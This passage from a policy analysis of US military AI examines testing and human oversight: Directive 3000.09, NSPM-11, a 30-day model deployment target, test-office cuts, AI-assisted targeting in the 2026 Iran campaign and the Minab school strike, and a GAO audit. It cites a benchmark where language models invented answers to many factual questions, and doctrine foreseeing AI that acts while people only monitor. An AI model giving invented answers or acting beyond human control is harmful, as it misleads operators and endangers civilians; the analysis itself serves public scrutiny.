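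The directive also requires a weapon to stop or consult its operator if it can't keep to the commander's limits of time and area. If machine learning or anything else changes how the weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and three before fielding, with two officials serving on both panels. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

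These are serious requirements, but they set no maximum failure rate. A weapon must be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures", and officials decide what is sufficient. Outsiders can rarely check their decisions. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

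The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon, so neither the malware detector nor the search tool has to meet its testing rule. Software that proposes targets for people to approve seems to fall outside it too. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses how the definitions would have to change for the whole chain from detection to strike to count as a weapon.

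Some weapons can already operate autonomously, and only policy keeps a person in charge of them. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but wait for an operator's decision to attack. If testers examine only the mode that requires an operator's decision, a wartime policy change could immediately put an untested mode into use.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The Pentagon appears not to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best public guide to US policy.

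NSPM-11 requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as maintaining "a level of performance" in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Covering those conditions improves on the Pentagon's 2020 principles, which called for testing only within a system's defined uses. But the definition, like similar ones from ISO/IEC, doesn't specify the range of circumstances or a minimum level of performance.

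Kane and Chaudhry object that NSPM-11 named no office responsible for this assurance and provided no money for it. The first objection is only partly right, because the memorandum gave the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods. The objection about money is fair, since the robustness research the memorandum orders depends on future funding from Congress.

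Like the Pentagon's, the reliability principle in NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for well-defined uses and for testing within them throughout a system's life, but it also lists robustness among the properties to test. Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on "dependable" AI, covers office software as well as weapons and ties the level of scrutiny to the risk. This is closer to the graded position than a rule for weapons alone would be. Neither document sets a numerical standard for a vehicle detector.

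### New models within 30 days

Hegseth's January strategy calls for the Pentagon to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He wrote that models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day". That is often true on average, but a new version can still fail on inputs that the old one handled. A month is long enough to run thousands of automated questions but far too short for a field exercise like those planned in DARPA's SABER programme, which last nine months each.

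The 30-day target is easier to defend for a search tool, where an old model also has drawbacks. But the strategy sets the same target whatever the stakes, and it calls for rapid updates "across all echelons". It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and it created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy doesn't exempt Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, from the board's power, though that doesn't mean the board has waived it.

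The strategy requires progress reports on speed, usage and effect on missions, but does not specify a measure of errors. A project leader who has to report deployment speed every month has an incentive to shorten testing.

The Pentagon also has fewer independent testers than before. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials of new weapons, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The cut leaves fewer people to question the results of trials, though it doesn't halve the amount of testing, because the military services run most trials themselves.

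Kane and Chaudhry support removing many old barriers but think the 30-day target defeats its own purpose. They argue that if nobody has identified how a model fails, operators will learn to distrust it and work around it. They cite a benchmark in which leading language models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. That benchmark dates from April 2025, so current models may do much better, but the wide range still shows how little a buyer can infer about one model from another.

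These policies haven't always produced speed either. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

### Targets in Iran

The US campaign against Iran in early 2026 is the largest known test of AI-assisted targeting. Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Other accounts say the US military struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, which is different from generating them. Maven's users say it has since supported as many as 5,000 targets in a day.

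These numbers leave little time for human review. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams worked without a break, each would have about 14 minutes per target, or less than three minutes at 5,000 targets a day. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war, which would considerably reduce the time pressure. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the degree of human oversight in the campaign as unclear.

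Maven was first used to find objects in video, but RUSI now also lists tools that combine intelligence, rank courses of action, match weapons to targets and estimate harm to civilians. An early error can therefore affect several later steps, each of which may look correct to the person reviewing it.

On 28 February a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. According to The Western Journal, UN investigators counted 157 dead, about 123 of them children, while RUSI puts the toll at nearly 200. The Western Journal also cites a Bloomberg report that the military's internal review blamed outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on Maven. RUSI attributes the strike to faulty historical data and considers it a human rather than a machine error.

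The two explanations are compatible. People failed to correct an old record, and trust in the software may have kept others from noticing the error. A more robust image model would not have helped if nobody used it to check the building again. A rule that blocks any target without recent imagery might have helped, and ordinary software can enforce such a rule.

The strike can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate. In 1999, without any AI, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of bad map information. A fair comparison would need figures for civilian deaths per strike on similar targets with and without Maven. The published accounts of the campaign don't provide that comparison, so Work's argument remains untested in this war.

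The Pentagon is preparing for more autonomy. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, its targeting doctrine, revised in April without public disclosure, describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The doctrine also says future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice rather than future wars.

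### Ten projects out of 378

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's own guidelines for responsible AI in October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by that February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The auditors surveyed 10 officials about 10 projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the main answers:

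- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to support strong conclusions about 378. Even if the GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. But it chose them from selected parts of the department, and some were at an early stage. The answers also describe how teams work, not how often their systems fail. A careful team should identify risks, so the four officials who reported none may deserve more attention than the six who did. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because without monitoring nobody collects the field data that is supposed to justify early deployment.

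The GAO's findings about staff don't depend on the survey. The division that supports responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times. A council meant to help the services solve shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to address the staffing needs and give the council a charter, but had not carried them out by 22 October. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

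New organisations for autonomous weapons are growing faster. On 30 September Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, 2026). An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2 December 2026). The office in charge can influence testing priorities across the services, so it could have every new drone tested against the same skilled attackers before fielding. But it must also report to senior leaders on how quickly the services adopt those drones, which gives it a reason to keep the tests short.
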